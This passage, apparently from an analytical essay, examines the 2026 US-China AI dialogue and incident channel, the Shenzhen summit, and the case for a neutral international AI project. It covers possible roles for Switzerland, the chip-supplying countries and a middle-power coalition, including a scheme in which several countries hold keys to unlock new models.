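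During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the United States and China committed to holding a regular dialogue on AI to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and to setting up a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House and the State Council, China's cabinet, published nearly identical texts.

| | White House text | State Council text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
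| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

Trump prefers to call all AI "super intelligence", so the American title doesn't mean the two countries are negotiating about superintelligence in the sense used here. The White House said both sides had agreed to the new name, but the Chinese text kept the old one.

Neither text explains what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what kind of event would call for using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information about who would staff the channel or what either government should do after an alert. The article cites Christopher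 LaRoche, who warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

Some officials and journalists have likened the new channel to the Cold War hotline. The 1963 agreement between Washington and Moscow specified the hotline's equipment and its cable route through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki. The superpowers took another eight years to agree on which nuclear accidents each had to report. Both agreements were worth having, but neither stopped the arms race, and Soviet stockpiles kept growing into the 1980s.

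### Did the November round happen?

It isn't clear that officials held a separate round of talks on AI. On 10 November Bessent said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later the governments still hadn't announced a date. Trump and Xi met on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi's call for more coordination on safety risks and for AI to stay under human control, but mentions no separate session on AI.

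American accounts describe slightly more progress. Trump told NBC that both leaders wanted "at least minimum guardrails" but hadn't defined the term, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The agreement he described is broader than the one Xi and President Biden reached in 2024, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but Xinhua's summary doesn't include it. Neither country could easily check whether the other was complying. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the disputes over AI chips remained open. The presidents planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

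### The distance to a neutral project

| What a neutral project would need | What the two governments had announced by late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| A shared view of the danger | General support for human control, and undefined "minimum guardrails" |
| Warnings about accidents | A channel, with no public definition of an incident |
| Common tests for new models | An American expectation that the two sides would exchange methods |
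| A register of chips, with inspections | Nothing |
| Shared models and computing power | Nothing, and tighter American chip controls |
| Penalties for a secret project | Nothing |

The announced measures deal with accidents and misunderstandings. They don't reduce either side's fear of the other's lead, because Beijing wouldn't learn how capable the best American models are from an alert about a runaway system. They also require no sacrifice, which is probably why the governments could agree on them quickly. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) still thought the summit was useful, because its working groups might keep disputes from escalating.

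Small steps like these could lead to larger ones. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with technical information that isn't sensitive, and officials who exchange it for a few years might learn how far to trust each other. But limited cooperation can also replace a deeper deal, because a safer race, though good for everyone, makes the neutral project less necessary. In the running example, if the dialogue reduced the risk of catastrophe in a race from 15% to 10%, a leader would join the project only if its chance of winning the race was below 72%, compared with 83% before.

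OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called for a one-page deal between the two countries. A page is enough when each side can easily see whether the other is keeping its promise. The clause that made Belgium neutral in 1839 was two sentences long. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles needed far more space for inspection rules and lists of sites than for the promise to destroy the missiles.

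A one-page AI deal could commit both governments to report accidents, keep humans in charge of weapons and begin work on inspections. It might also state that neither will seek a decisive advantage, but signing it wouldn't stop either from seeking one. Roosevelt and Churchill's 1944 promise to keep sharing atomic technology was also about a page long, and the first American law on atomic technology overrode it. A short deal would be most useful as a public commitment to negotiate a longer one.

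### Countries that cannot win

A country with no chance of winning the race would get only what the winner chose to give it. An American ally might strongly prefer an American victory to a Chinese one and still gain from a neutral project. Suppose the ally values an American victory at 40, a Chinese one at 0 and a shared catastrophe at −100. If the United States has a 70% chance of winning and the race carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, the race is worth about 9 to the ally. The ally would prefer a neutral project with a 3% risk of catastrophe if it valued the project's success at more than about 12, a fifth of what each rival would get in the running example.

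Countries like this could contribute several things that the rivals can't supply themselves:

- **A site.** A third country could host meetings, inspectors, part of the encrypted weights or, if it had the electricity, data centres.
- **Chipmaking equipment.** The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. Japan supplies many of the chemicals and tools, South Korea makes most of the high-bandwidth memory, and Taiwan manufactures the chips.
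- **Money.** Norway's sovereign wealth fund holds about $2 trillion, and the Gulf states have large funds of their own.
- **Legitimacy.** A project with members from every region would be harder to portray as two superpowers dividing the world between them.

The newsletter AI Safety in China summarises a Chinese expert's warning against letting a handful of technologically advanced countries govern AI without the Global South. A joint lab with only two members would also exclude the Global South.

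Third countries' actions so far fit the prediction less well. Several governments, including France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates, have mostly invested in domestic computing capacity. This doesn't show that they would dislike a neutral project. A government can order chips on its own but must persuade others to join an international project, and each would prefer that another government anger Washington by proposing one.

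### How neutral could they be?

Switzerland looks like the obvious host. The great powers recognised its neutrality in 1815, Geneva hosted the 2024 AI talks, and CERN has operated on the French border since the 1950s. Swiss universities have built a public language model, Apertus, on a supercomputer with about 10,000 Nvidia chips.

Switzerland probably could not host the main training site. It uses about 6.5 gigawatts of electricity on average, so a one-gigawatt data centre would raise demand by about 15%. It also relies on American chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that would have limited how many advanced AI chips Switzerland could import, while exempting 18 closer allies. The Trump administration cancelled the rule before companies had to comply. Another president could introduce a similar one, and a Swiss project would then need American permission to expand.

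Neutrality also depends on both rivals believing in it. When Switzerland adopted the European Union's sanctions after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Moscow said Switzerland was no longer neutral and refused to let it represent Ukrainian interests in Russia. CERN ended its cooperation agreement with Russia in 2024. A conflict over Taiwan could put a Swiss-hosted AI project in the same position, with Washington demanding sanctions and Beijing treating them as a breach of neutrality.

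An older Swiss case is more worrying for anyone who wants a neutral country to hold keys or weights. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 100 countries. Many of the governments that bought the machines trusted them partly because they were Swiss, and the Americans and Germans read those governments' messages for decades. China would want to inspect the equipment itself, whichever country hosted it.

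The chip-supply countries have more power than Switzerland but less freedom to use it. The Netherlands has never allowed ASML to ship an extreme ultraviolet machine to China, largely because of American pressure. Washington can also apply its export rules to foreign equipment that contains American technology, and ASML builds the machines' light sources in San Diego. South Korea, Japan and Taiwan rely on American forces for their security. So far, these countries' control over the supply chain has mainly helped the United States.

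China can apply pressure too. In late 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China blocked exports from the company's Chinese factory, European carmakers began to run short of simple chips, and the Dutch suspended the control order within weeks. The United Arab Emirates faced similar pressure from the United States, and its leading AI company, G42, removed Chinese equipment so that it could work with American firms.

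### A coalition of middle powers

A group of countries would be harder to pressure than one alone. At Davos in January 2026, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, argued that middle powers should act together, and said Canada was working with like-minded democracies so that it wouldn't have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers" on AI. He did not call for a neutral project, and Beijing would probably see a coalition of democracies as an American one.

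A coalition could build its own frontier AI, as in the earlier case where American allies pooled resources around a European programme. Its members would not have to depend on a superpower, but their project would add a competitor. In Gan's model, three labs race harder than two. A third project would slow the race only if it shared its results with both rivals.

Alternatively, the coalition could bargain. In *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* (2025), Amadori, Alfour and colleagues propose that middle powers ban superintelligence among themselves and use trade restrictions to push the United States and China into joining. The chip suppliers would be the most important members. If the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all stopped supplying both rivals, neither could add many advanced chips. But existing data centres would keep running,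 and they might be enough to build superintelligence if a rival was already close. Each supplier would also lose its best customers, and three of the four would be defying the United States, which protects them.

These countries might be better suited to a more modest role, holding the deciding votes in a project that the rivals ran together. Suppose the United States, China and three other countries each held one key, and any three keys unlocked the newest model. Neither superpower could unlock it without two partners, and neither could block it alone, which would avoid the deadlock of a two-member lab. Even together, the superpowers would need a third country to unlock it, so they would find it harder to use the project to divide the world between them.

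The choice of the three would matter. If each had an independent 20% chance of giving in to American pressure, the United States would have about a 10% chance of getting the two extra keys it needed. If all three relied on American chips and would all give in or hold out together, the chance would be 20%. Beijing and Washington would presumably each want at least one key holder that the other couldn't threaten.
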